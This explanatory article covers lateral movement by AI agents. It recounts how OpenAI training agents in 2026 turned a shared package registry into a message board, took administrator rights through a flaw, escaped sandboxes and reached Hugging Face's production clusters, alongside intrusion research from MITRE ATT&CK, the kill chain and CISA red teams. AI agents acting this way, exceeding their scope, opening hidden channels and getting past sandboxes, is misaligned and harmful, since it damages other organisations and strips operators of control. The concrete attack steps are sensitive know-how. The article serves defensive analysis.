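# Lateral movement by AI agents in shared infrastructure and the lessons of intrusion research

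## Lateral movement, scope and shared infrastructure

In May 2026 OpenAI gave agents in training a shared credential for an internal package registry, the server from which they installed software. The agents also used the credential to leave each other notes on the server, asking for files and information they needed for their tasks.

The agents posted their notes "without exploiting a vulnerability", according to OpenAI's technical report on what followed, but OpenAI had not meant them to communicate. By July, agents at OpenAI were going through the registry to reach the internet and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

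Security specialists call this kind of progress lateral movement, which means using control of one system to gain access to another. For example, someone who has taken over a laptop finds a saved password on it and logs in to a file server. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of intruders' methods, defines lateral movement as techniques "that adversaries use to enter and control remote systems on a network". These include logging in with legitimate credentials, which may be stealthier than installing tools, according to the catalogue. A credential is a password, token or key that proves an identity to a system. Software also has identities, called service accounts, and intruders can use their credentials in the same way.

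Lateral movement is closely related to privilege escalation, which means gaining more rights on a system than its owners granted. The US cybersecurity agency CISA gives root access and local administrator rights as examples. NHIMG, a training and reference site on machine identities, observes that vendors' guidance varies on where one term ends and the other begins. The registry example shows why the boundary is unclear. An agent that turns an ordinary registry credential into an administrator's has escalated its privileges on the registry. Once it can run its own commands there, it also has a second machine to work from, with that machine's network connections.

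ATT&CK defines lateral movement as something an adversary does, but the mechanics don't require an adversary. A login with a borrowed token opens the same files no matter who makes it or why.

### Agents and where they run

*Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, defines an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus the software that equips it with tools "to take a range of discretionary actions". A run is one agent's work on one task from start to finish, which can take minutes or days.

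Operators usually run an agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to limit what the agent's code can reach. OpenAI's sandboxes were containers, a fresh one for each run, with a command line, Python, a browser and a package installer. A container gives a program its own files and its own view of the machine, but all ordinary containers on one machine share a kernel, the core of the operating system. A flaw in the kernel can therefore let code out of its container and onto the machine. A virtual machine has its own kernel and is harder to escape.

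Organisations with many containers run them on a cluster, a group of machines managed by the same software, most often Kubernetes. This software assigns each container to a machine and holds many of the secrets the containers need. Administrator rights over a cluster therefore give an intruder far more access than control of any one container in it.

Sandboxes also restrict outbound connections, especially to the public internet. This makes software work harder, because programs depend on packages published there. The usual solution is an internal package registry that works as a mirror. It fetches packages from the public source, caches them and serves the copies to everyone inside. OpenAI used JFrog's Artifactory this way so that containers would not have to contact public registries themselves. The registry was part of the security design, but it also had a path to the internet that the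 containers lacked.

### Reachable, permitted and intended actions

What an agent can do, what it may do and what somebody wanted it to do are three different sets of actions.

The reachable set is everything the agent can technically bring about. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) formally defines a similar set, the actions an agent can produce given its model, tools, credentials and execution environment. In the paper's example, a research agent can construct a valid order to a stockbroker although its authority excludes placing orders. A prompt telling the agent that it is a research analyst may steer it, but does not by itself create an enforced boundary. The reachable set also grows with the agent's skill. An agent that can discover an unknown flaw in the registry can reach more than a weaker agent in an identical sandbox, and the operator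 has no list of the additional actions open to it.

The permitted set holds what the access rules are meant to allow, not everything the software lets through. On 26 June, agents exploited a flaw in the registry that made it issue a valid administrator credential to the holder of an ordinary one. The registry then accepted that credential, but nobody at OpenAI had given agents administrator rights.

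The intended set is the agent's scope: the systems, data and actions that the people who set the task meant it to use. Overreach is action outside that set by an agent still pursuing its task, or a goal derived from it, with no attacker directing it. The registry supplies a case of each combination that matters:

| What agents did with the registry | Reachable | Permitted | Intended |
|---|---|---|---|
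| Installed software packages | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Left notes for other agents | Yes | Yes | No |
| Obtained administrator rights through a flaw | Yes | No | No |

Leaving notes is permitted overreach, because it falls outside the task but breaks no access rule. Taking administrator rights is rule-breaking overreach. Neither kind has to involve lateral movement. An agent that deletes the wrong emails in a mailbox it was supposed to tidy has overreached without entering another system. The notes gave no agent control of a second system, but they did spread information that agents later used to gain that control.

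Permitted overreach is possible because access rules are coarser than tasks. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) gives the everyday example of a user who lets an agent review one public issue on the code-hosting site GitHub, which may give the agent access to every repository that the GitHub tool exposes. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) locates the gap in the software that connects models to tools, which often decides which tools an agent has but doesn't separately authorize each call. If a support agent has a refund tool and the system accepts whatever amount and destination the model fills in, the system has, in the paper's words, "delegated the authorization decision to an untrusted parser".

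Better access control narrows the gap between what an agent is permitted to do and what its user intends, but does not close it. The large cloud providers can already restrict which categories of tool an agent may call and under which identity. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) credits them with solving the infrastructure part of the problem, but finds that they leave open whether a particular call is authorised for a particular task on behalf of a particular user. That question is hard because a computer can look up the permitted actions but not the intended ones, which exist mostly in somebody's head and in a few sentences of instructions. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) draws the same contrast between precise role-based access rules and the authority people grant in ordinary language, which is ambiguous and depends on context.

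Whether an agent stays within scope often depends on its sequence of actions rather than on any single action. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) defines a run as locally authorised if the rules allow each action in the state in which the agent takes it. Such a run can still violate a policy on the run as a whole, such as the requirement that actions stay within the user's task. A check can therefore judge every step correctly and still approve a run that nobody wanted. For example, a few thousand entries on a package server that reply to one another are a communication channel, even though one stray file there means very little.

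People are also less sure of their own intentions than the diagram of three sets suggests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. In the group that wrote standing rules in advance (allow, ask or never), 148 out-of-scope actions went through, and participants had personally approved 133 of them when the system asked. They may have clicked without thinking, or some may have decided that they did not mind. It seems best to say that a later approval enlarges the permitted set but does not change the original scope, because otherwise a careless click would bring an overreaching action into scope. Yan also counts the approved actions as out of scope.

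The nearest figures on how common each kind of overreach is come from *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which classifies failures that users reported. It counts 498 cases of agents acting outside the intended scope of the task (7.5%) and 88 of agents bypassing or disabling security controls (1.3%). These categories do not exactly match permitted and rule-breaking overreach, and users can only report what they notice. Still, the ratio of more than five to one suggests that a defender who looks only for broken rules will miss most overreach.

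The table leaves out actions that the task needs but the rules forbid. An agent that stays in scope stops at such an action and reports the conflict. Working around the rule is rule-breaking overreach, even though it serves the task, because whoever wrote the rule meant it to hold.

### Overreaching, hijacked and misused agents

An agent may also end up where it should not be because an attacker has hijacked it. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page or an email, and the agent follows them. The agent's original task is legitimate, and the harmful aim comes from the attacker. *AGENTCAP* (2026), which proposes a defence, assumes an adversary who may control retrieved content, tool outputs or messages between agents, and who uses that control to make the model propose actions the adversary has chosen.

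A misused agent has a malicious task from the start, as when a criminal tells it to break into a company and it tries. It may never go beyond the scope the criminal intended, so it counts as an intruder, or an intruder's tool, rather than a case of overreach. OpenAI expects attackers to start using groups of cooperating agents deliberately and considers this a near-term threat to businesses.

NIST's request for information divides the risks in a similar way. It separates attacks through hostile data, models with deliberately placed backdoors, and uncompromised models whose behaviour still threatens security, for instance because they follow the literal wording of a goal and miss its purpose. NIST's announcement of the request described this third risk, which is overreach or very close to it, as models taking actions that harm security "even in the absence of adversarial inputs". The request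 excludes the misuse of agents for cyberattacks.

In practice, overreach and hijacking can be hard to distinguish. The best evidence is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for which staff of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the July incident from inside OpenAI. Agents that found the message board received requests and assignments from other agents, and METR thinks they may have taken these for instructions. From the receiving agent's position, this looks like injection, because text from an unauthorised source changed what it did. But the senders were other agents with similar tasks, and no attacker directed any of them. The group's behaviour still fits the definition of overreach, though a filter built to catch injected instructions might have caught some of the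 messages.

An agent may know that it is overreaching even when no attacker is involved. METR found agents whose written reasoning acknowledged that they were outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra" (HF is Hugging Face). Such an agent still lacks the kind of hostile aim that brings a human intruder to a network.

### Why shared services matter

Isolation between runs is limited by the services they share. If an operator starts *n* agents in *n* unconnected sandboxes, and all of them can read from and write to one store, then *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of agents can exchange data without any sandbox failing. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board in July, which makes about 720,000 possible pairs.

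Agents can communicate through a store that does not look writable. According to METR, agents could post on that board with only the minimal permissions needed to install packages, and Artifactory does not separate the activity of different users. Agents could see traces of one another's package requests in the cache before any of them tried to communicate. A store also persists after the runs that use it, so an agent can leave its findings for agents that start later. This removes the separation in time between runs, which operators may never have thought of as a safeguard.

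Many of OpenAI's research workloads shared a single credential by design. When thousands of runs use the same credential, a record of its use does not identify the run responsible, and revoking it cuts off the well-behaved runs too. Any flaw that gives one run extra rights will also work for the others. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new research workloads in early July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the registry.

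Shared services also extend an agent's reach. If a sandbox may contact the registry and the registry may contact the internet, an agent that can make the registry forward its requests can reach the internet too. OpenAI's workloads had no direct internet connection, but the company concluded that this was not enough where shared services offered "transitive paths outside the intended environment". Other shared services can also connect systems. ATT&CK's lateral movement techniques include planting harmful content in shared storage, where another system will run it, and using stolen application tokens.

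Defenders have spent many years learning to notice intruders who move like this. Much of that work relies on signs that the intruder does not belong, such as a stolen credential, a login from an unusual place or a program that should not be on the machine. An overreaching agent does belong, because its operator started it, gave it the credential and expects it to be busy. If it breaks access rules, it may leave much the same traces as an intruder, and OpenAI compares its agents' behaviour to that of coordinated human attackers. If it stays within the rules, the records may show only that a registry is in use. Defenders need to know which detection methods built for intruders still work on an agent that means no harm, and whether they can detect it while it is only leaving notes or only after it has taken over the server.

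## How intruders move from one system to the next

Intruders usually start on whatever machine they can get into, often an employee's workstation or a neglected web server, and then move one system at a time toward the machine they want.

### The movement cycle

On each system they reach, intruders go through roughly the same steps:

1. They survey the surroundings. They want to know which other machines this one talks to, which accounts exist and who administers what. An ordinary account is often enough for this, because organisations keep directories so that people and programs can find one another.
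2. They obtain a credential for another system, or find a flaw in one. Credentials turn up in a machine's memory, in scripts, in saved command histories and in old backups.
3. They enter the next system, by logging in with the credential or by exploiting the flaw.
4. They gain more rights there. Intruders can often explore a network without special privileges but need higher permissions to achieve their objectives, as CISA notes. Administrator rights also expose the credentials of other people who use the machine.

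Then they start again from the new system, usually with more credentials than before.

*Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009) calls one version of this an identity snowball attack and explains it using Kerberos, a widely used login system. When an employee, Alice, logs in, her computer exchanges her password for a ticket and stores the ticket so that she doesn't have to retype her password for every file server. The ticket lets the computer act for her, and an intruder who controls the computer can use the ticket without learning her password. The intruder then tries every machine on which Alice has administrator rights, looks there for other users' tickets, and if necessary waits for someone to log in.

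Most modern identity services trust a computer to make requests for the person using it, so an intruder who takes over the computer can make requests as that person. In an identity snowball attack, the intruder uses this access to take over more computers, then does the same with the accounts of the people using them. Kerberos works as designed throughout the attack. In 2009, Dunagan and colleagues knew of no such attack on the internal network of a large enterprise, but government testers now use the method routinely.

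A lack of credentials can stop the cycle. CISA (2024) described an operation by its red team, testers who imitate intruders, against a US federal agency. The testers were stuck in one part of the network because they had no credentials for the rest. Later they found an administrator's credentials and could move freely.

### The kill chain

Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin of the defence company Lockheed Martin wrote the best-known description of an intrusion from beginning to end. Their paper *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (2011) deals with well-resourced groups whose campaigns last for years. Antivirus software and intrusion detection concentrated on vulnerabilities, they argued, and incident response began only after an intrusion had succeeded. They wanted defenders to study the intruder's whole operation instead, and divided it into seven stages, which they called the kill chain:

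1. Reconnaissance: the intruder chooses a target and researches it.
2. Weaponization: the intruder prepares something harmful to send, such as a document with hidden code.
3. Delivery: the document reaches the target, for instance by email.
4. Exploitation: the hidden code runs.
5. Installation: the intruder adds a way of getting back in later.
6. Command and control: the compromised machine opens a channel through which the intruder can give it instructions.
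7. Actions on objectives: the intruder does what the operation was for, such as copying data.

Each stage depends on the ones before it, so a defender who stops any one of them defeats the attack. For example, if an email filter blocks the document, the document can't exploit an unpatched flaw on the recipient's computer.

Blocking one step stops an attempt that depends on a single route, but it is less reliable against a patient intruder, who can find another. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes a red team assessment in which the testers sent phishing emails to 13 people. One recipient ran the attached programs, but a technical control blocked them. The testers then searched the organisation's internet-facing systems and got in through a web server. Nobody had read the alert produced by the blocked attempt, so the defenders gained less from the block than they could have.

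The kill chain also covers lateral movement only briefly. Hutchins and colleagues mention it under the seventh and last stage, where an intruder may use the first machine as a stepping stone to others. If an intruder spends two months moving between servers, repeatedly surveying, exploiting and installing, all of that activity falls under stage seven. The model therefore helps defenders most with the initial break-in and less with what follows.

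### Lateral movement in MITRE ATT&CK

The ATT&CK catalogue lists lateral movement separately and is much more detailed. Its tactics are an intruder's immediate aims, such as obtaining credentials, and its techniques are ways of achieving them, such as reading credentials from a file. Version 20, which MITRE released on 13 October 2026, has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 more specific sub-techniques for enterprise networks, according to that month's *Updates* (MITRE, 2026).

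Unlike the kill chain's stages, the tactics have no fixed order. O'Reilly's *Chapter 4. The Adversary’s Modus Operandi* explains that their order depends on the target and on the attackers' skills and resources. An intruder can go from discovery to credential access to lateral movement and back to discovery, so the tactics describe the movement cycle better than a sequence of seven stages does.

Lateral movement is tactic TA0008 in MITRE ATT&CK and has one of the catalogue's shorter lists of techniques. Before a reorganisation in April 2026, the catalogue listed 9 techniques for lateral movement and 34 for discovery. The table describes six of the 9 in general terms, with examples from the kind of infrastructure that agents share.

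| Technique | What the intruder does | Example on shared infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation of Remote Services | Uses a software flaw in a service on another machine | Taking over an internal package registry |
| Remote Services | Logs in to a service meant for remote access, with a valid account | Connecting to a virtual machine through the cloud provider's own console |
| Use Alternate Authentication Material | Presents a token, ticket or similar item in place of a password | Using the token of a container's service account |
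| Software Deployment Tools | Gives orders through the system that administrators use to manage many machines | Running a program on every server in a group |
| Taint Shared Content | Puts harmful content where other systems or people will open it | Altering code in a shared repository |
| Remote Service Session Hijacking | Takes over a connection that somebody else has already opened | Using an administrator's open session on a server |

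The other three are phishing from inside the organisation, copying tools between machines, and spreading by removable media such as USB sticks.

Five of the six techniques in the table, all but Exploitation of Remote Services, need no software flaw if the intruder has suitable credentials or permissions. This is one reason lateral movement is hard to see. An intruder who uses a management server to install a program on 500 machines is using it the same way administrators routinely do.

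Defenders who run containers need to look beyond ATT&CK's lateral movement tactic (TA0008). ATT&CK classifies an escape from a container to its host machine as privilege escalation, although the intruder may gain access to every other container on that host. It classifies the theft of credentials from a container's management interface as credential access. Because tactics describe the intruder's aim, one event on a cluster can belong under several of them, and a team that counts only alerts labelled "lateral movement" will undercount how often intruders move between systems.

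MITRE revises the catalogue as intruders and their targets change. ThaiCERT's *MITRE Releases ATT&CK Framework Version 18* (2025) reports new techniques for Kubernetes, cloud databases and the automated pipelines that build and release software. In April 2026 MITRE replaced Defense Evasion, a very large tactic, with Stealth and Defense Impairment (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). The October version added techniques that involve AI, along with a record of an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems.

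### How far an intruder can get

A list of techniques does not tell an organisation how much of its own network an intruder could reach. To work that out, researchers draw the network as a graph. In the version that Dunagan and colleagues used, the nodes are machines, accounts and groups of accounts. An arrow, or directed edge, from one node to another means that whoever controls the first can control the second. They included four kinds of edge:

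- from a machine to each account that logs in to it, because the machine holds the account's ticket
- from an account to each group it belongs to
- from an account to each machine it administers
- from a group to each machine its members administer.

The exposure of a foothold *s*, written *R*(*s*), is the set of other machines an intruder can reach from *s* by following any path of edges. Its size, |*R*(*s*)|, is the number of other machines at risk if *s* is compromised. A configuration change that removes an edge, such as taking Alice out of a group, may shrink this set.

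Suppose that 20 sandboxes share one package registry, and that whoever controls a sandbox can take over the registry. The registry stores a credential for the control plane of a cluster, which is the software that manages the cluster's machines. The control plane here runs on a machine of its own and controls 50 worker nodes, the machines that do the cluster's work. An intruder in one sandbox can reach the registry, the control plane and the workers:

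|*R*(*s*)| = 1 + 1 + 50 = 52

Now somebody deletes the stored credential. The edge from the registry to the control plane disappears, and the intruder can reach one machine, the registry. Other changes of similar effort achieve far less:

| Change | Machines that one sandbox can reach | Sum over all 20 sandboxes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52 | 1,040 |
| Remove one worker node from the cluster | 51 | 1,020 |
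| Cut one sandbox off from the registry | 0 for that sandbox, 52 for each of the others | 988 |
| Delete the stored credential | 1 | 20 |

The credential matters so much because every path to the cluster requires it. Nobody can tell this from the registry alone, where the credential is one secret among others, or from any single sandbox, which doesn't hold it.

The result depends on which edges the graph includes. If an intruder on the registry can also alter the packages that sandboxes install, the graph has edges from the registry back to all 20 sandboxes. One sandbox can then also reach the 19 others, which raises the number of machines it can reach to 71. Deleting the credential reduces that number to 20.

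An edge also stands for control, not just a network connection. A sandbox that is only allowed to install packages has no edge to the registry until somebody finds a flaw in the registry. Fixing that flaw would eliminate the exposure, which is better than deleting the credential. But operators can fix only the flaws they know about, whereas they can list the credentials they have stored.

Real graphs are much larger. Dunagan and colleagues took 8.5 days of records from an unnamed organisation in March 2007 and built a graph of 197,631 machines, 91,563 accounts, 62,725 groups and about 4.5 million edges. They picked 1,000 machines at random from those that people had logged in to. From 981 of these, an intruder could have compromised more than 1,000 other machines. They did not publish how many more, for confidentiality.

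This assumes that people keep logging in to the same machines, so a patient intruder eventually catches every ticket. Dunagan and colleagues also tried an assumption that favours the defender, in which each ticket disappears immediately after the login and no login recurs. An intruder starting from the median point could still compromise over 700 machines within a day.

Intruders can cross a whole organisation along paths that nobody planned. For example, someone gives a large group administrator rights on a machine for a demonstration and forgets to withdraw them. Or an administrator uses a powerful account to run a script on thousands of computers, and leaves a usable authentication ticket on each. Each decision is reasonable in its own context, but together they create these paths.

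Heat-ray, the system in the paper, looks for edges whose removal would do most to break up the graph. It does this by approximately solving a problem called sparsest cut, which asks for a small set of edges that separates the graph into two large parts. It shows an administrator the best candidates, learns from the answers which kinds of change the administrator will accept, and repeats the search. After one round, 453 of 1,000 sampled machines could still lead to more than 1,000 others, and after ten rounds, 41 could. By then the system had made 9,000 proposals, 1,745 of them practicable by the researchers' criteria, and the work had taken less than three hours.

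Simple rules did worse. Dunagan and colleagues tried removing the administrator rights of 167 groups that combined many members with many machines, but more than 503 of every 1,000 starting points remained dangerous. Limiting powerful accounts to one machine each left more than 776 dangerous, and using both measures together left more than 240. A rule that looks at one group or account at a time can miss the few edges that connect large parts of the network.

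These figures were calculated for one organisation almost twenty years ago, and nobody tested them by attacking its network. The model leaves out firewalls, which would have blocked some paths, and software flaws, which would have opened others. It seems best to read the numbers as evidence of how quickly ordinary permissions add up rather than as an estimate for networks today. Some detectors still use a similar graph and add logins as they happen. Intruders can also draw such a graph, as a CISA red team did in 2022.

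### What CISA's red teams found

CISA runs security assessments for organisations that request them. In the first phase, its testers try to get in and avoid detection. In the second, they deliberately do things that should provoke a response.

CISA (2023) described a three-month assessment of a large critical infrastructure organisation with sites across the United States. The team checked more than three million internet addresses and found no easily exploitable service, so it phished seven employees. Two ran a harmful file, which gave the team access to workstations at two sites.

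From one of these, the team collected directory data for BloodHound, an open-source tool that maps accounts, groups and permissions as a graph. It used the data to look for ordinary users with administrator rights on a SharePoint server, a Microsoft system for sharing documents. A second round of phishing caught one of them, whose rights gave the team control of the server. The server was set to keep the login tickets of everybody who used it. Through it, the team obtained the ticket of a domain controller, the machine that decides who may log in to what on a Windows network. The team could then forge tickets for other accounts. For more than ten years, the organisation had not changed the password that protects such tickets.

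Firewalls separated the sites but allowed traffic to the servers that distribute software to the organisation's computers. The team used these servers to move between sites. It then used the system for managing employees' devices to take full control of workstations belonging to people who worked with two sensitive business systems. A request for a second login factor stopped the team at one of these systems, and the team ran out of time at the other.

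The team saw no sign that anyone had noticed it during this phase. It then staged 13 events to attract attention, and 10 of them drew no reaction, including the use of a stolen administrator account to run a program on a domain controller, a plain example of lateral movement. The other three were detected. Defenders stopped a mass query of the directory and isolated the computer behind it, antivirus software removed a well-known malicious file, and four employees reported a simulated ransomware attack. All three events were either very noisy or already known to the software. CISA's summary is therefore slightly too harsh in saying that the organisation detected nothing even when the team tried to trigger a response.

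Some ordinary precautions slowed the team down by removing edges from the graph. The team collected scrambled passwords for 610 service accounts but could not crack any of them, and it found no useful credentials on shared file servers.

The organisation in CISA's later report had many more such edges. After its phishing failed, the team found a web shell, a small program that lets whoever finds it run commands, on one of the organisation's Linux servers. It was probably left over from an earlier programme that invited outsiders to look for vulnerabilities. The web server's account had more rights than it needed, so the team could become administrator. That gave the team access to a shared file store with the home directories of hundreds of users.

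The store contained 61 private keys for logging in to other Linux machines. The keys gave the team two accounts with full control of hundreds of servers. Most of these servers had no direct connection to the internet, but an open internal proxy forwarded the team's traffic, much as the package registry later did for OpenAI's agents. The team also reached a server that administrators used to configure other servers, and a key on it gave access to six sensitive business systems. About two weeks after getting in, the team used a certificate from the same file store to help take over a domain controller, from which it could reach nearly any Windows machine. It did not find a path to the network where the organisation's industrial equipment ran.

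These defenders did considerably better, though CISA helped by telling the organisation about the web shell and a flaw on the same server, both of which it had judged too dangerous to leave unreported. The organisation's staff took the website off the public internet and declared an incident a week later. Over several weeks they cut off much of the CISA team's access, until it had only four machines left. Eventually the team and its contacts at the organisation asked the defenders to only watch, so that the exercise could continue.

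The staff discovered the intrusion on the configuration server because they had recorded how people normally used its most powerful key and could see that somebody was using it at unusual times and for unusual durations. Network connection records also helped them follow the team through the Linux systems, although they had no central record of logins there and had to query each machine by hand.

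On Windows, the defenders missed the forged tickets and the copying of credentials from the domain controller. Nobody was monitoring the login system for unusual activity. The alert for new domain administrators was switched off when the attacking team created one, though it worked once someone turned it on. The difference between the two halves of the network suggests that monitoring identities matters a good deal, but it is impossible to say how much the Linux defenders would have found without CISA's warning.

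CISA's newest assessment, from August 2026, gives a better comparison because the testers attacked two organisations at the same time with similar methods. At a government body, analysts received alerts about the intrusion, but the software had rated them low or medium, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that the analysts were overwhelmed by false alarms. They examined some alerts from a software distribution server. *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) reports that they could not establish who owned the server or what it was for, and marked the activity as a false positive. The testers read the analysts' email to check whether anybody had noticed them, and found that nobody had.

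The other organisation, a water utility, isolated all three initially compromised machines within 20 minutes, according to eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* (2026). By the logic of the kill chain, that attack had failed. The testers continued by assuming that an intruder had got in some other way. On a software distribution server, they found a plain text file containing the password for a service account with powerful rights over a domain controller. They used that account to take over the whole domain.

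## How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face in July 2026

In about two months, OpenAI's agents went from leaving notes on a package registry to controlling servers at another company. Most of the agents in the July attack were working on tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. Each task requires an agent to break into software using a specified flaw and bring back a "flag", a string that proves it got in. METR estimates that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not plan to release. The other 5% or so ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking because it wanted to measure the models' maximum capability.

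OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks from 7 July. About 1,200 of them used one message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face published its findings on 27 July as *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, which Schneier (2026) quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. The company recovered about 17,600 actions (17,613 by the daily totals Dubach cites in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*). The true number was almost certainly larger, because Hugging Face worked mainly from logs on one outside server that the agents had used.

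Fortune (2026) reports that most of the recovered actions failed, but these failures did little to hinder the agents. Hugging Face's team concluded that agents let an attacker test many more paths and replace failed ones much faster (quoted in Willison, 2026).

### From notes to administrator rights

The earliest known file that an agent left on the registry dates from 20 April. On 8 May, an agent with no internet connection needed documents on Google Drive to complete a spreadsheet. It tried to make the registry fetch them, but this failed and accidentally put a file on the server. Four days later, another agent could not reach a protein database file it needed, so it left a note asking others to upload the file if they found it. Agents began finding such notes the next day.

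On 26 May, agents managed to use the registry as a relay to the internet. In this method, called server-side request forgery, a program gets a server to send requests to an address the program cannot reach itself. According to OpenAI, a flaw let the agents choose where the registry sent its requests, and tips on the message board helped them find that flaw.

Agents in a different training workload went online that day through a web cache that OpenAI had provided. They found six access tokens that Hugging Face users had exposed publicly, and used them to create a repository and run a small proxy on Hugging Face's servers. This happened more than six weeks before the July intrusion, and OpenAI has no evidence that the two are linked.

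On 26 June, agents turned the shared credential into an administrator's by exploiting an old function for renewing credentials, which did not properly check what they submitted. Within 22 minutes they had created two administrator accounts of their own, so they no longer depended on the flaw. Administrators can extend the registry with plugins, and by 29 June agents were using plugins to run commands on the server.

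The agents used the registry so heavily that it stopped working late on 4 July. Over the next two days OpenAI replaced it with a clean copy, blocked the faulty renewal function and removed the shared credential from new workloads. This also erased the message board. Three attempts to relay requests through the new registry failed on 6 July, but the registry was still connected to the internet and still accepted some requests from users who had not logged in.

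### The message board returns

OpenAI restarted its hacking evaluations on 7 July. At 00:06 on 8 July (all times are UTC), an agent reached a public bug tracker on the internet through the rebuilt registry.

Agents also found a new way to write to each other. They could create folders in the registry's cache without a credential, so they put messages in the folder names. METR traced the main message board to an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. The agent had concluded that the task was impossible as set, and had seen from the cache that other agents were using the same registry. It asked for ideas in its first message, and three hours later 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

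OpenAI dates the first post on the rebuilt registry to 16:01 on 8 July. METR says the main board started at about 23:00, and that a smaller board, which worked differently, opened about five hours before that. The two accounts may be compatible, because METR also found that PHASEONE10841 had learned to create folders seven hours before it used one to ask for help. OpenAI is probably dating the first folder, and METR the first real message.

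Long messages did not fit in a folder name, so agents cut files into hundreds or thousands of pieces and wrote scripts to reassemble them. About 1.2 million entries in the cache held roughly 6,000 files and 63,000 separate messages.

Replacing the server had removed the old messages, but OpenAI's research model had gone through part of its training while the earlier board and the relay existed. OpenAI thinks this training had reinforced the habit of looking for improvised channels. The agents using the clean copy were therefore more likely than most to turn it into a message board again.

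### A base on a customer's server

The relay was awkward to use because the registry could send only certain kinds of request. On 9 July, agents found a better option in a web application on the cloud computing platform Modal, where a customer was running CyberGym, a benchmark much like ExploitGym. An agent searched the application for a solution to its task from an earlier run. It found none, but it gained full control of the container running the application.

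The agents now had a machine outside OpenAI with an ordinary internet connection. They could run scripts on it, send requests in any form and keep their tools there. They used it as a base for the rest of the campaign.

OpenAI says that the agents exploited the application to gain control of the container. Modal's chief technology officer told Reuters that the customer had published an endpoint that let anyone on the internet run code in its sandboxes, and that nobody had compromised Modal itself (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). So the agents may have needed a flaw to control the container, but the customer's missing login check already let them run code, which was most of what they wanted.

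OpenAI's and Hugging Face's times for this step differ by several hours. Hugging Face places the first recovered action at 02:28 on 9 July and the first command with full administrator rights on the outside machine at 04:01. The earliest code execution OpenAI confirmed there was at 08:30, and the earliest administrator access was at 11:34, although OpenAI also records that complete instructions for breaking in were on the message board at 03:32. Hugging Face's earlier times are probably more accurate because it had logs from the machine itself.

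The agents also took over a user's account at a storage service that OpenAI calls Organization 1. They found the login details in a public archive of pasted text and used the account to store tools and stolen data. In an update to its first public statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) reported that agents had used four outside accounts during the attack, each on a different service, and had used two of those accounts only for reading.

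Two agents broke out of their sandboxes that day and took control of the virtual machines around them. The second agent tried to reach the internet from its virtual machine, but OpenAI's network rules blocked it, so it went out through the registry instead. OpenAI's July statement had described agents moving through the research environment until they reached a machine with internet access. The August report is the better guide to the route because it gives much more detail and identifies the registry as the main way out.

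### Fourteen tokens and a harmful dataset

PHASEONE10841 had found a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that it thought might be useful, and asked the board whether anyone had a credential. On the morning of 10 July, an agent called 38148c found Hugging Face users' access tokens in a public dataset, so it did not have to break in anywhere to get them. OpenAI reports 14 tokens, all with write permission, while METR mentions only two working credentials. 38148c posted what it had found, and agents in other runs could use it at once.

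The tokens let agents act as ordinary users of Hugging Face. They could upload datasets, but they had no rights on the company's servers. The agents gained those rights through the dataset preview feature. To show the first rows of an uploaded dataset, Hugging Face opens it on machines called workers, which were part of the company's production systems. Anyone who could upload a dataset could therefore choose a file for a production worker to read.

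At 04:38 on 11 July, a dataset from 38148c made a worker return some of its internal files. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) explains that the software checked which web addresses a dataset referred to, but not whether it referred to files on the worker's disk. The files contained the worker's source code and credentials for Hugging Face's production systems, and the credentials were on the message board 26 minutes later.

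At this point the agents could read from a worker but not control it. In the afternoon they found a second flaw, which made the same software treat part of a dataset's configuration as instructions to carry out. At 16:07, they used this flaw to run a command on a worker for the first time. METR credits this to an agent called JAN183411, which then became one of the main coordinators of the attack.

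An agent wrote a small control program for the compromised workers. Every five seconds the program checked a public Hugging Face dataset for new commands, and it uploaded the results there, so the agents never had to connect to the workers directly. By OpenAI's count, the agents eventually ran code on 41 workers. Hugging Face recovered 1,135 actions from 10 July and 7,677 from 11 July, by far the busiest day.

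### From one worker to several clusters

The agents got in through the two flaws, then moved mostly with valid credentials that carried too many rights. The table follows Hugging Face's findings as *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (noze and trackr.live, 2026) reports them.

| When | What the agents used | What they gained | Why it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 July, by 19:53 | The credentials of the machine under a worker, from the cloud provider's metadata service | Tokens for the service accounts of a storage driver, valid for 24 hours | Containers could contact the metadata service |
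| 11 July, 19:53 | A storage driver's token | Full control of one machine, and then a self-restarting presence on eleven | The driver was allowed to create containers anywhere in the cluster |
| 11 July, evening | Access to the cluster's stored secrets | Many more credentials, including one object with 136 keys | Compromised accounts were allowed to read secrets |
| 11 July, 22:43 | The credential of a shared connector | Administrator rights on two clusters within one second | A setup error had put the connector's account in the group of unrestricted administrators |
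| 12 July | A signing key from the secrets | Tokens that the agents made themselves and Hugging Face's systems accepted | A compromised workload could read the key |
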